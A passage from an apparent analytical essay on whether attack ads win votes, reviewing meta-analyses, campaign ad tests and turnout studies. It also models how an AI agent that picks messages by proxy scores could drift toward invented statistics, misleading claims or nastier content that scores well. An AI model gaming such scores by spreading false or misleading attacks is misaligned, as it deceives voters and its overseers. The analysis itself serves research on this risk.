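He then classified the claims in presidential campaign ads going back to 1960. Vanderbilt University's *Negative ads play crucial role in political campaigns, says Vanderbilt professor* (2006) quotes him as saying that negative claims were more likely than positive ones to be about issues and to come with evidence. They were also more specific. Geer thinks this is because an attack needs proof to be believed, while few people ask for proof that a candidate cares about schools.

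According to Geer in *John Geer's Attack Ad Hall of Fame*, a 1964 attack ad cited seven pieces of evidence that Barry Goldwater wanted to change Social Security. By contrast, Michael Dukakis ran a positive ad in 1988 about having balanced ten budgets in a row. He had, but Geer points out in WNYC Studios' *Accentuate the Negative* that the Massachusetts constitution required it. Viewers who took the ad as proof that Dukakis was careful with money were misled.

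Some of the rare cases in which late persuasion seemed to work also fit Geer's argument. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then mailed them the Republican senator's record. Many of them wrongly believed he was consistently pro-choice. Support moved by 3.9 points. The mailer was an attack, but it corrected a false belief. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers criticizing the Republican governor over an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters seemed to move against him and white voters toward him, so the canvassing group removed many white voters from its list. Kalla and Broockman warn that results like these could be flukes. If they are real, accurate criticism can win votes when a campaign sends it to the right people.

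The weak point in Geer's defense is that evidence can mislead. He recorded whether a claim came with evidence, but chose not to judge whether the evidence was sound. By that standard, "Hale voted against school lunches" does well because it cites a real vote. Geer's favorite attack ad has a similar flaw. It shows real footage of Dukakis riding in a tank, but adds the sound of a truck's grinding gears to suggest that he couldn't run the tank smoothly.

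His data also cover only the candidates' own ads, and outside groups now do much of the attacking. In an interview for WNYC, Brooke Gladstone objected that the claims in the Swift Boat ads were "pretty much made up". Geer replied that those ads were unusual and that the real problem was the attention the news media gave them. That attention may explain how the claims spread, but it doesn't make them informative.

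It is also unclear whether the need for proof that Geer describes would constrain an AI agent. Human campaigns document their attacks because opponents and reporters will challenge them. An agent that tests drafts on a simulated audience, or on people who see an ad once in a survey, gets its score before anyone has checked the facts, so an invented statistic may score as well as a real one.

Made-up attacks may even have an advantage over true ones. Broockman and Kalla, in *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election and found that voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about. Voters have already heard most of the true attacks on a famous opponent, which helps explain why those attacks do so little, but a made-up claim is always new. The skeptics' reason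 for expecting little from accurate attacks therefore applies less well to lies.

### Close races and cheap messages

An effect close to zero can still be worth having. If a campaign reaches all 2 million voters in a state and wins one in 800 of them from its opponent, it gains 2,500 votes and the opponent loses 2,500, so the margin shifts by 5,000. That is a quarter of a percentage point, which would decide only the very closest races. Coppock and colleagues make a similar point about their own small estimates and say campaigns may be right to keep buying ads.

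Whether a small effect is worth pursuing depends on its cost. Suppose a campaign will pay up to $100 for each vote added to its margin. Winning over an opponent's voter adds two votes, so if one in 800 contacts succeeds, each contact is worth 25 cents. A visit from a paid canvasser costs far more, but an automated text exchange might cost less. AI could therefore make it worthwhile to send messages, including attacks, that would once have wasted money. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that LLMs can already write messages that change opinions, though opinions on policy may be easier to change than the choice between a Democrat and a Republican.

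AI reduces the cost of making an ad more than the cost of showing it to people. A Cato Institute brief on the Facebook and Instagram study estimates that an extra $1,000 of advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes, compared with about six for television in earlier research. Most of that money pays for placing the ads. If a campaign spends $10,000 making its ads and $90,000 placing them, free production saves it only a tenth of the total. The saving matters more in a race like Hale and Marsh's, where a candidate who could once afford a single leaflet could now send a different attack to every neighborhood. Local races also often have no party labels, so the finding of zero effect is weak evidence about them.

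AI agents could affect campaigns more by making testing cheaper than by making writing cheaper. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*, report that the canvassing group they worked with used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, they estimate, this gained the group an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. The estimate relies on comparisons over time, which are weaker evidence than a randomized test. Kalla and Broockman thought few campaigns could afford such experiments. An agent could plan and analyze them at little cost, although someone would still have to pay to survey real voters.

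Even a well-funded agent would struggle to detect the smallest effects. It would need about 1.3 million people in each group to distinguish a message that wins over one voter in 800 from one that wins over nobody. Its choice between attack and praise in the last weeks of a general election could therefore be mostly luck. This supports the skeptics' claim that selecting for votes would not steadily push an agent toward attacks. But it wouldn't push the agent away from them either, so the agent might keep roughly the mix of attack and praise it started with.

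## The case that the answer depends on how the system is scored

The third prediction is that the value of attacking depends on the race and on the score used, whereas the first two cases assume that attacking either wins votes or doesn't. An agent that selects messages by their scores could therefore run a harsh campaign in one city and a cheerful one in the next.

People have already selected messages this way on a large scale. Future Forward, the biggest outside group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, tested thousands of messages, ranked them and approved only those that scored well, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Inside the Secretive Ad-Testing Factory for Kamala Harris* (2024). The results led the group away from the harshest attacks. Late in the race, it told Democrats in an email that "Attacking Trump's Fascism Is Not That Persuasive", The Independent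 reported. In the same email, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the group wrote that purely negative attacks on Trump's character did less well than contrast messages that also described Harris's plans.

Some Democrats later judged this a bad choice. One told The Wall Street Journal that the group's reluctance to go negative was a "fundamental mistake", according to The Daily Beast. Fortune (2026) reports that the party's review of the election, which its own chair called substandard, also faulted the decision not to run negative ads "at the scale required". Harris's defeat doesn't show who was right. But the tests could have been accurate and still a poor guide, because a test of one more attack measures only that attack's added effect on voters who have already heard dozens, not what would happen to Trump's standing if the attacks let up for months.

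### The best message and the average one

Studies of negative campaigning usually compare averages, but an agent runs the best ad it can find, so how much ads vary in effectiveness also matters.

Attacks on the same person can differ widely in their effects. In the Center for American Progress Action Fund's *Civis CAPAF Trump Persuasion Messaging Experiment* (2019), the attack that called Trump ineffective moved vote choice the most, mainly among white voters without college degrees. Some of the other attacks backfired slightly on some measures.

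Suppose an agent has ten ads whose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best ad beats the average one by about 0.77 points. An agent with a perfect test would pick the best ad and gain the full 0.77 points.

Suppose attacks and positive ads work equally well on average, but the effects of attacks have a spread of 0.8 points and those of positive ads have a spread of 0.4. The best of ten attacks would then be about 1.23 points above average, and the best of ten positive ads about 0.62. An agent that measured the effects of all 20 ads without error would choose an attack about 88% of the time. Even if the average attack were half a point worse than the average positive ad, the best attack would usually still win.

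The effects of attack ads might well vary more than those of positive ads, because an attack can reveal something voters didn't know or provoke a backlash, and an ad about a candidate's childhood rarely does either. But the 0.8 and 0.4 are invented, and if the effects of positive ads varied more, the same arithmetic would favor positive ads.

*Contrast, Don't Just Criticize* describes a 2026 test by Grow Progress, a company that sells message tests, in which 6,000 adults saw either one of six political messages or a nonpolitical one. Contrast messages did best, negative ones had "clear limits", and the effect of positive ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The test included only two messages in each tone, so it is weak evidence about which tone the best of 100 drafts would have.

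### What a noisy test picks

Real tests contain error. If τ is the true spread among ads and σ is the typical error in each ad's score, an agent that picks the top scorer of ten gains, on average,

1.54 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²).

If the ads' true effects have a spread of 0.5 points and the test has an error of 1.5, choosing the top-scoring ad gains only about 0.24 points, less than a third of what a perfect test would give. That ad will score about 2.4 points above average, so nine-tenths of its apparent lead is luck.

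Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes it from regret, which is the value lost by not picking the best option. In the example, the chosen ad is really worth 0.24 points and the best one 0.77, so the regret is 0.53 points. Correcting the winner's score reduces the overestimate but doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. In the paper's simulations, picking the option with the highest raw score did well at limiting regret.

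A correction matters more when the agent is deciding whether to replace a running ad. Suppose Marsh has a positive ad whose effect is well established, and his agent tests ten attacks that are each half a point worse. With a test error of 1.5 points, the best-looking attack will on average appear 1.8 points better than the current ad. An agent that goes by the raw score will switch and lose votes. If Marsh had been running a good attack and the agent had drafted ten weak positive ads, it would make the opposite mistake. Noise therefore tends to push the agent toward whichever kind of message it drafts most.

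Political ads are especially prone to this problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on companies' online experiments, explains that the bias typically grows with the noise in a test and shrinks as the true effect grows. Campaign ads have small effects, and campaigns test them on few people, so the tests are noisy.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the average according to how much of it is likely to be luck. This could make a campaign more negative. With the same 20 ads, if attacks vary twice as much as positive ads and the test error is 1.5 points, an agent that used raw scores would choose an attack only about 57% of the time, because luck would outweigh the difference in spread. An agent that corrected its scores using both spreads would choose an attack about 98% of the time. If an attack and a positive ad each scored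 2 points above average, it would estimate the attack at 0.44 points above average and the positive ad at 0.13, because a high score is less likely to be luck in a group whose true effects vary more.

Of these inputs, only the 0.5-point spread comes close to a measurement. Hewitt and colleagues estimated a spread of 0.47 points for ads in 2020 races below the presidency, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.85. The result is very sensitive to the spread. Using Coppock and colleagues' estimate of 2.2 points for the 2016 presidential ads would raise the gain from the noisy ten-ad test from 0.24 points to 2.8.

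The test error is assumed, and is roughly what a yes-or-no question about vote choice would give with 1,100 viewers per ad. The tests that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed averaged between 348 and 717 viewers per ad, depending on the type of race. Smaller samples make the error larger, although analysts can reduce it by adjusting for each viewer's party. The bell curves and the different spreads for attacks and positive ads are also assumptions.

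### More drafts, weaker tests

An agent can write 1,000 ads as easily as ten, but it can't test 1,000 as accurately on the same budget. Showing ten ads to 1,100 people each costs $27,500 at the $2.50 a person that Hewitt and colleagues assume. If the agent divides the same 11,000 people among 100 ads, each ad gets only 110 people, and the scores become so noisy that the expected gain falls from 0.24 points to 0.13. A better design would drop weak drafts early and test the rest on more people.

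A simulated audience is attractive because surveys are expensive and it can score every draft for almost nothing. Suppose its scores match the ads' true effects no more closely than the noisy ten-ad test does, with a correlation of about 0.32 (1 would be a perfect match). Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would then gain about 0.51 points, twice as much as the survey of real people.

The same selection also strengthens anything else that happens to raise the simulated score. Suppose harshness has no effect on real votes but has a correlation of 0.5 with the simulated score. The winner of ten drafts would be 0.77 standard deviations harsher than the average draft, and the winner of 1,000 would be 1.62 harsher. The candidate would gain votes and the campaign would become much nastier, but the nastiness would not have caused the gain.

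### Ways a score can depart from votes

Even a survey of real voters can measure the wrong thing. The table gives invented results for four of Marsh's ads, per 1,000 viewers.

| Ad | Hale's votes, next day | Marsh's votes, next day | Marsh's margin, next day | Marsh's margin on Election Day, after Hale replies | Online shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marsh has a plan to freeze bus fares." | −3 | **+5** | +8 | +5 | 10 |
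| "Hale raised your bus fare. Marsh will fight to freeze it." | −6 | +4 | +10 | **+6** | 30 |
| "Hale is a leech and a clown." | **−12** | −9 | +3 | −1 | **200** |
| "Hale voted against school lunches." | −11 | +3 | **+14** | −2 | 90 |

Each ad is best by at least one score. Only the margin on Election Day decides the race, and the contrast ad, which is accurate, does best on that score.

If the system is scored only on the votes the opponent loses, it chooses the insult, because the score leaves out the nine votes Marsh loses to backlash. Some real tests have the same flaw. When a campaign's survey asked only about voting for the opponent, Hewitt and colleagues had to treat any fall in the opponent's support as the ad's whole effect. If the survey asks only about voting for Marsh, the system makes the opposite error, choosing the positive ad and undervaluing every attack.

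A next-day score favors ads with large immediate effects, even if those effects fade quickly. An ad that gains 2 points but loses half of its effect every week is worth about an eighth of a point after four weeks, while one that gains 1 point and loses a tenth of its effect every week is still worth about two-thirds of a point. It isn't clear whether this error favors attacks. A next-day test overvalues them if they shock people and then fade, but undervalues them if they are what voters remember. Hewitt and colleagues say there is little evidence on which ads last longer. They reanalyzed ads about policy that researchers had tested twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time, which suggests that early rankings are at least somewhat informative.

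Most tests also show one side's ad without the other side's reply. The school-lunch ad does best the next day, when nobody has told viewers that Hale backed a separate bill to pay for the lunches. Scoring an ad without the reply therefore favors claims that are easy to rebut, which will often be misleading. It also overvalues attacks on issues where the attacker has a worse record than the target.

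Of the proxies, attention most clearly favors the insult, which viewers share 20 times as often as the positive ad. But a score that ignores attention is also wrong. Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* criticizes Democrats' message tests for ignoring whether anyone will hear the message. An ad that wins over one viewer in 200 and spreads to 100,000 people gains 500 voters, while one that wins over one in 100 but reaches only 20,000 gains 200. The second ad would still score higher in a survey that pays people to watch both.

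Donations are another poor substitute for votes, since they come mostly from people who have already chosen a side. The Brennan Center found that candidates' online ads in the 2024 general election were about evenly split between persuading voters and raising money. Parties and outside groups, which concentrated on persuasion, were much more likely than candidates to run negative ads. Fundraising therefore can't be the main reason online campaigns are negative, although it could still push an individual candidate's agent toward negative ads.

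Operators can also write rules into the score, for example by deducting points for false claims.

### What would count against this view

The theory that the answer depends on how the system is scored could explain any result. It is useful only if it predicts that changing the score will change which messages the system selects.

Researchers could test this by giving one agent the same drafts several times and changing only the score, from next-day votes to votes a month later, or from the target's losses to the margin. If the agent chose the same tone every time, the view would be wrong, or at least unimportant. The view would also be doubtful if one tone kept winning in very different races. Suppose an agent tested ten attacks and ten positive ads in each of 50 races. If tone made no difference, an attack would come first in about 25 races, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If attacks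 came first in 45, and still did so when the score included backlash, delay and the opponent's reply, the first prediction would be right about attacks. If positive ads came first in 45, the skeptics would be right. Hewitt and colleagues found no tone that did consistently better across the three sets of races they studied, which fits the third view but is much weaker evidence than such a test would provide.

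The drafts could also matter more than the score, since an agent that drafts mostly attacks will usually choose one. In that case, the best way to predict the agent's behavior would be to look at the model that writes the drafts and the instructions people give it.

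## Do attacks win votes?

On average, attacks and positive messages seem to win about the same number of votes. Political scientists have found this in reviews of the research, in campaigns' own ad tests and in field experiments. But their estimates are less precise than people who quote them tend to assume.

### Two reviews, eight years apart

Lau, Sigelman and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements*, combined 123 findings from 52 studies and concluded that negative ads were no more effective than positive ones. They also tested eleven hypotheses about when attacks might have a clear effect, and rejected all eleven. By mid-2006 there were 294 findings in 111 studies, and the number of findings on how people actually voted had risen from 5 to 16. The methods had also improved, so Lau and colleagues published a new analysis in 2007.

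For the second review, the researchers asked about 275 scholars for unpublished work. They included a finding only if it compared more negative ads or campaigns with less negative ones. The results therefore show what a candidate gains by going negative instead of staying positive or neutral, not what a candidate gains by advertising at all.

The team first converted each finding into an effect size. That is simple for an experiment, but many studies of real campaigns used regression, a statistical method meant to hold other influences constant. The team converted those results with the formula 2*t*/√*df*, where *t* is the estimate divided by its typical error and *df* is roughly the number of cases. A study of 400 voters with a *t* of 1 gets an effect size of 0.1. They weighted each finding by its number of cases. Finally, they corrected for unreliable measurement, because a vague questionnaire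 makes a real difference look smaller. Most studies did not report how reliable their measures were, so the team often had to assume a figure.

| Outcome | Findings | Simple average | Weighted by size | Also corrected for measurement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the ad or campaign | 21 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
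| Liking for the target | 31 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.37 | −0.16 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| Liking for attacker compared with target | 10 | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Vote intention | 27 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Actual vote | 16 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

In the rows on liking and votes, a positive number favors the attacker, so 0.14 means voters liked the target less. The typical errors are for the fully corrected figures.

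The evidence supports Schweidel's claim that voters remember attacks fairly well, but it does not show that remembering them wins votes for the attacker. Of the 43 findings on votes, 12 favored the attacker, and only 5 of those were sizable. Another 5 findings of similar size went against the attacker, and the rest were small.

The average effects are close to zero, but the uncertainty is large by the standards of an election. If one standard deviation is treated as 50 percentage points, the estimated effect on vote intention is a loss of about 1 point for the attacker, with a 95% range from a 9-point loss to a 7-point gain. For actual votes, the estimate is a loss of about 2 points, with a range from a 5-point loss to a 1-point gain. The conversion is rough because some of the studies compared whole races instead of individual voters. Even so, the estimates are too imprecise to detect a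 half-point advantage, which a campaign would pay a lot for.

Lau and colleagues checked whether the result differed between experiments and surveys, students and the general public, real and invented candidates, and written ads and those with audio and video. None of these made a consistent difference to votes or to liking. Attacks also didn't work better for challengers than for incumbents. Challengers usually trail, so this fits poorly with Skaperdas and Grofman's model, which predicts that trailing candidates gain more from attacking. But dividing 43 findings among so many categories leaves few in each, so the researchers could have missed a real difference.

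Benoit, Leshner and Chattopadhyay (2007) pointed out that if attacks and positive ads do equally well, it could mean that both work or that neither does. For *A Meta-Analysis of Political Advertising*, they therefore collected studies that compared people who saw ads with people who didn't, or the same people before and after. They found that political ads did change attitudes and candidate preferences, which suggests that both tones work to some degree, at least when researchers ask soon afterward.

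Later overviews such as Political Communication's *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning* and the Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* still draw on the 2007 figures. The most quoted numbers about attacks therefore come from research finished by mid-2006, before most campaigns advertised on social media.

### How much attackers lose

Lau and colleagues concluded that attackers might or might not lose more than their targets. The corrected figures suggest that an attack hurts the attacker (−0.21) more than the target (0.14), but they come from partly different sets of studies. Only ten findings compared the effects on both candidates directly, and their average of −0.13 has a typical error twice as large as the estimate.

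Benoit and colleagues also describe a 2002 review by Allen and Burrell, which had similar results. Its correlations convert to about 0.12 standard deviations of harm to the ad's target and 0.30 to its sponsor.

The largest drops in liking for the candidates appear in small experiments with invented candidates. David Bullock showed ads about two imaginary state senate candidates to 451 people waiting for jury duty. Compared with positive ads, attacks lowered liking for the target by 1.40 standard deviations and liking for the sponsor by 1.52. Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney matched the ads from 97 real Senate races with surveys of 6,110 people, and found that attacks lowered liking for the target by 0.03 to 0.07 and liking for the sponsor by 0.05 at most. People who know nothing about two candidates except one attack ad will judge them by it, while voters in a real Senate race also know the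 candidates' parties and have seen other ads. An agent that tests its drafts on people who have never heard of the candidates might therefore overestimate both the harm to the target and the backlash against the sponsor.

People also think worse of an attack ad when it is uncivil. Deborah Brooks and John Geer showed 1,748 people positive ads, civil attacks or uncivil attacks from a hypothetical candidate for Congress. People rated the civil attacks 0.14 standard deviations lower than the positive ads for fairness and informativeness, and the uncivil ones 0.51 lower. By this measure, voters would rate "Hale is a leech and a clown" well below the true line about her bus-fare votes. But an ad that voters find unfair can still change their votes.

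In a partisan race, backlash against an attack may lose a candidate few votes because voters tend to stick with their party, which is also why attacks win few votes. A Democrat who thinks slightly less of the Democratic candidate for running a harsh ad will usually still vote for that candidate. In races without party labels, such as many city council races, voters have less reason to overlook the ad.

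### What campaigns' own tests show

The 2007 review combined studies that used very different methods. Hewitt and colleagues could use one method throughout because they had the complete archive of candidate ads that US campaigns tested on the Swayable platform in 2018 and 2020. The archive held 146 experiments with 617 ads from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Campaigns could not keep unfavorable tests out of it, so it avoids the usual problem of missing studies. But the campaigns were all Democratic or left-leaning, so it contains no evidence about Republican ads.

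In each experiment, people were randomly assigned to watch either one of the campaign's ads or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to 100 points. Two or three student assistants rated each ad's tone and other features.

The table gives the results for vote choice from the study's *Online Appendix* (2024). The last two rows compare contrast ads and positive ads with purely negative ones. Typical errors are in parentheses.

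| | 2018 races | 2020 races below president | 2020 presidential race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an ad (points) | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Spread of true effects (points) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Contrast minus negative | +0.6 (1.0) | −0.5 (0.4) | +0.7 (0.2) |
| Positive minus negative | −1.4 (0.9) | +0.2 (0.3) | +0.3 (0.1) |

The article gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

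Negative ads did somewhat better than positive ones in 2018 and slightly worse in both sets of 2020 races. The only difference clearly larger than chance would produce was the advantage of contrast ads in the 2020 presidential race, where the average contrast ad moved vote choice by about 1.3 points and the average purely negative ad by about 0.6. Future Forward's 2024 tests also favored contrast ads over pure attacks. But contrast ads did no better in the other 2020 races, and Coppock and colleagues' estimates for 2016 leaned toward attack ads. A campaign that chose its tone based on one election could easily have chosen the wrong one for the next.

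For example, ads that used anger moved vote choice by 3.0 points more than other ads in 2018, with a typical error of 1.0. In 2020, the advantage was 0.4 points in races below the presidency and 0.2 in the presidential race, neither distinguishable from zero. An agent that learned to write angry ads from the 2018 results would have gained little from them in 2020. The 2018 result may have been partly luck, since the researchers tested many features and a few were bound to look effective by chance.

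Which tone looked better also depended on how the ads were scored. In the 2020 races below the presidency, positive ads did 1.2 points worse than negative ones at changing how favorably people viewed the candidates, a gap well beyond the typical error of 0.4. On vote choice, positive ads did 0.2 points better in a comparison of mostly the same ads. An agent scored on favorability would have learned to attack, but attacking had no clear advantage on vote choice.

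Tone also explained little of why some ads worked better than others. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ads' true effects on vote choice in 2018, 2% in the 2020 races below the presidency and 12% in the 2020 presidential race. Most of the variation was among ads of the same tone, so a campaign had more to gain from finding the most effective ad of either tone than from choosing between attacking and staying positive.

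These gaps would be much smaller outside a survey. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with research on actual elections, and estimate that watching an ad in a survey changes stated vote choice roughly 100 times as much as seeing one on television changes real votes. At that rate, the 0.7-point advantage of contrast ads shrinks to 0.007 points per viewing. If all 5 million voters in a state saw the ad once, that would be about 350 votes.

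The more effective tone might vary from race to race. Broockman and Kalla found in 2020 that people are easier to persuade about a candidate they know less well, and after four years of Trump's presidency, many voters knew less about Biden than about Trump. If familiarity mattered most, Democrats stood to gain more by praising Biden than by attacking Trump, and Republicans more by attacking Biden than by praising Trump. That would fit the weak showing of purely negative ads in the Swayable tests of the presidential race. It would also mean that two agents running the same software in the same election could learn different tones, with the better-known candidate's agent learning to attack and the other learning to praise.

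### Experiments that randomize tone

The Swayable tests randomly assigned people to ads, but campaigns chose what the ads contained, so attacks and positive ads may also have differed in subject, evidence or quality. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues stress that their comparisons of tone are descriptive. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to write messages that differ only in tone and randomly assign people to them.

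Kevin Arceneaux and David Nickerson compared positive and negative messages in two experiments during the 2004 election. In Minnesota, a Democratic-leaning nonprofit gave young undecided voters either a positive or a negative message about an issue they cared about. In Los Angeles, another nonprofit did the same for two ballot measures, mainly with minority voters. In *Comparing Negative and Positive Campaign Messages* (Arceneaux and Nickerson, 2010), they report that personal contact could change how people meant to vote, but they found no systematic difference between the two tones in either experiment.

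Lau and colleagues give figures from an earlier version of the work, *Two Field Experiments Testing Negative Campaign Tactics* (Arceneaux and Nickerson, 2005). In Minnesota, the positive message did better at winning votes for John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, by 0.02 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. In Los Angeles, the negative messages did better by 0.04, or about 2 points. There was almost no backlash, perhaps because the messages came from nonprofits rather than a candidate.

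These averages, too, are less precise than they look. The Minnesota experiment covered 6,206 people, but most of its data came from a survey of 1,385. Even if the survey split evenly between the two messages, the typical error on the difference in votes would be about 2.7 points. The Los Angeles experiment covered 63,354 people, but its survey reached only 333, so the typical error would be about 5.5 points. Either tone could have had a 3-point advantage that these experiments missed.

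Later field experiments mostly measured outcomes other than vote choice. LSE's *New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action* (2019) describes four experiments in which Arceneaux, Nickerson and a colleague worked with civic organizations to deliver positive or negative messages about real policy proposals. Negative messages were little or no better than positive ones at getting people to vote or contact elected officials.

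By contrast, *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout* reports an experiment in which negative letters were sometimes more effective than positive ones. According to EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, the experiment covered two races for county legislatures in 2010. Researchers randomly sent regular primary voters a letter praising their party's candidate, a letter criticizing the opponent, or nothing. The letters also asked for donations. The outcomes were donations and turnout among people who already supported the party, so the result is weak evidence on whether attacks win anyone over. But it suggests that an agent with a fundraising goal could learn to attack even if attacks don't persuade anyone.

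An average effect can also hide differences among voters. In the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, in Italy, researchers worked with a candidate on a large door-to-door campaign and randomized positive and negative messages. Men and women responded very differently. An agent that measured each group's response separately could send attacks only to the groups where they worked, and so gain votes from them even if attacks gained nothing among voters as a whole.

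### What a zero average can hide

Campaigns don't attack at random, so comparing real campaigns that attack with those that don't can give a misleading estimate of what attacks do. Suppose that attacking always gains a candidate 2 points, and that without attacking, the weaker half of candidates would each get 44% of the vote and the stronger half 56%. If 80% of the weaker candidates attack but only 20% of the stronger ones do, the attackers average 48.4% and the others 53.6%. The attackers do 5.2 points worse on average, even though attacking gained each of them 2 points.

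One of the older studies in the 2007 review may show this effect. In 18 of 25 Senate campaigns from 1986, the candidate who attacked first did worse than earlier projections. Those candidates may have attacked because they could already tell their chances were getting worse. Researchers can adjust for the polls, but a campaign often knows things about its prospects that public polls don't show.

The opposite error arises because campaigns attack when they have good material. A campaign will run an attack if it can prove its opponent took bribes, but will talk about its own candidate if it has nothing to report. The attacks that reach voters are therefore stronger than the ones campaigns considered and dropped. Results from real ads would overstate what an agent could gain by attacking an opponent with a clean record, at least if the agent stuck to the truth.

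Randomization solves both problems when researchers also control the content, as Arceneaux and Nickerson did. The 2007 review found about the same effect on votes in experiments as in studies of real campaigns, so the tendency of trailing candidates to attack can't fully explain why the effect is zero.

A second objection is that the average mixes strong attacks with weak ones. This objection matters most for a campaign agent, because the agent would drop the weak attacks. Field experiments offer little help, since each usually tests only one or two messages of each kind. A large archive of ad tests is more informative, and Hewitt and colleagues' results confirm that ads of the same tone differ in their effects. But they estimated a single spread for all tones together, so we don't know whether attacks vary more than positive ads do. If they do, that would favor attacks whenever an agent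 picks its highest-scoring ad.

Lau and colleagues suggest that attacks may vary more because most candidates promote themselves with one or two general themes but try many different attack messages with smaller groups of voters. If so, candidates are more likely to find an attack that works well, but also more likely to run one that fails.

The third objection is that campaigns may already attack so much that one more attack would gain no more votes than a positive ad, even if the earlier attacks gained many more. Suppose Marsh's first attack on Hale gains 1.0 point, each further attack gains 0.1 points less than the last, and every positive ad gains 0.5 points. Marsh should attack five times, because a sixth attack would gain only 0.5 points, the same as a positive ad. A researcher who then tested one more ad of each kind would find no difference, even though the five attacks together gained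 1.5 points more than five positive ads would have.

This could explain the results from presidential races, where voters have heard almost everything. It explains the zero effect in the 2007 review less convincingly. If saturation hides the value of attacks, they should work especially well in experiments with invented candidates, whom nobody has attacked before. But Lau and colleagues found no consistent difference in votes between those experiments and studies of real candidates. The objection also assumes that campaigns know when their attacks have stopped winning votes, which is doubtful because professionals are poor at predicting which messages persuade.

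The main research designs handle these problems differently.

| Design | Campaigns choose when to attack and with what | Strong and weak attacks mixed together | Gains from attacking already used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing real campaigns | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Experiments with invented candidates | Solved | Rarely solved | Solved |
| Survey tests of many real ads | Partly solved | Solved with enough ads | Not solved late in a race |
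| Field experiments with matched messages | Solved | Rarely solved | Solved only where voters have heard little |
| Randomizing how much whole campaigns attack | Solved | Not solved | Solved |

The design in the last row would come closest to measuring how a policy of attacking affects votes. Researchers would randomly assign some campaigns to attack often and others rarely, from the first day, and then compare the official results. This would take roughly 400 races, more than any consultant works on, but a company whose agent handled messaging for hundreds of local candidates could run such a test. Its clients would have to let chance decide how often they attacked, and few candidates are likely to agree.

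## Does keeping opponents' voters at home pay?

An attack that converts nobody can still win an election if it keeps enough of the target's supporters at home, although each of them shifts the margin by only half as much as a convert would. Overall turnout figures can hide this effect. If Hale and Marsh each have 10,000 supporters and 60% of each group usually votes, an attack that lowers turnout by one percentage point among Hale's supporters and raises it by one point among Marsh's gives Marsh a 200-vote lead but leaves overall turnout unchanged.

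### Do attacks lower turnout in general?

Much of the fear that attacks drive people away from politics comes from Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994), in *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* They showed people a news broadcast containing a political ad and changed the ad's tone while keeping its pictures and sound otherwise the same. Seeing a negative ad lowered the share who intended to vote by about 5 percentage points. They also found lower turnout in the 1992 Senate races where the campaigns had been negative. They estimated that 6.4 million more people would have voted if every Senate campaign that year had been positive.

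Ansolabehere and Iyengar offered more than one explanation. Attacks might discourage the target's own supporters, who would find it easier to stay home than to switch sides, or they might disgust voters with both candidates. A campaign would gain if attacks discouraged its opponent's supporters, but it would also lose votes if they disgusted voters with both sides.

Five years later, in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, published in the same journal as the original finding, Wattenberg and Brians (1999) called the Senate analysis "deeply flawed" after trying to reproduce it from official returns. An earlier draft with the same title, Wattenberg and Brians (1996), gives examples. In Ohio, a state with a negative race, the original data showed 9.4% of presidential voters skipping the Senate contest, while the official returns showed 2.8%. In Alaska, the data were missing about 58,000 presidential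 votes and 39,000 Senate votes. Ansolabehere explained that his team had left out absentee ballots, but that would account for the Alaska figures only if a third of absentee voters had skipped the Senate race. In the official returns, turnout was still higher in positive races, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Wattenberg and Brians controlled for registration rules and the low turnout of Southern states.

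They also used a 1992 national survey, in which 82% of people who complained about negative ads said they had voted, compared with 76% of the rest. The draft treated this as evidence that attacks bring people out. The published article claimed only that attacks did not seem to keep people at home, and the caution was justified. Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon (1999) pointed out in their reply, *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data*, that remembering an ad is a poor measure of having seen it. People who plan to vote pay more attention to campaigns, so they will remember more ads even if the ads don't affect their turnout. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Negative Ads Really Hurt?*, the team also insisted that the errors in its Senate data didn't matter and stood by its conclusion.

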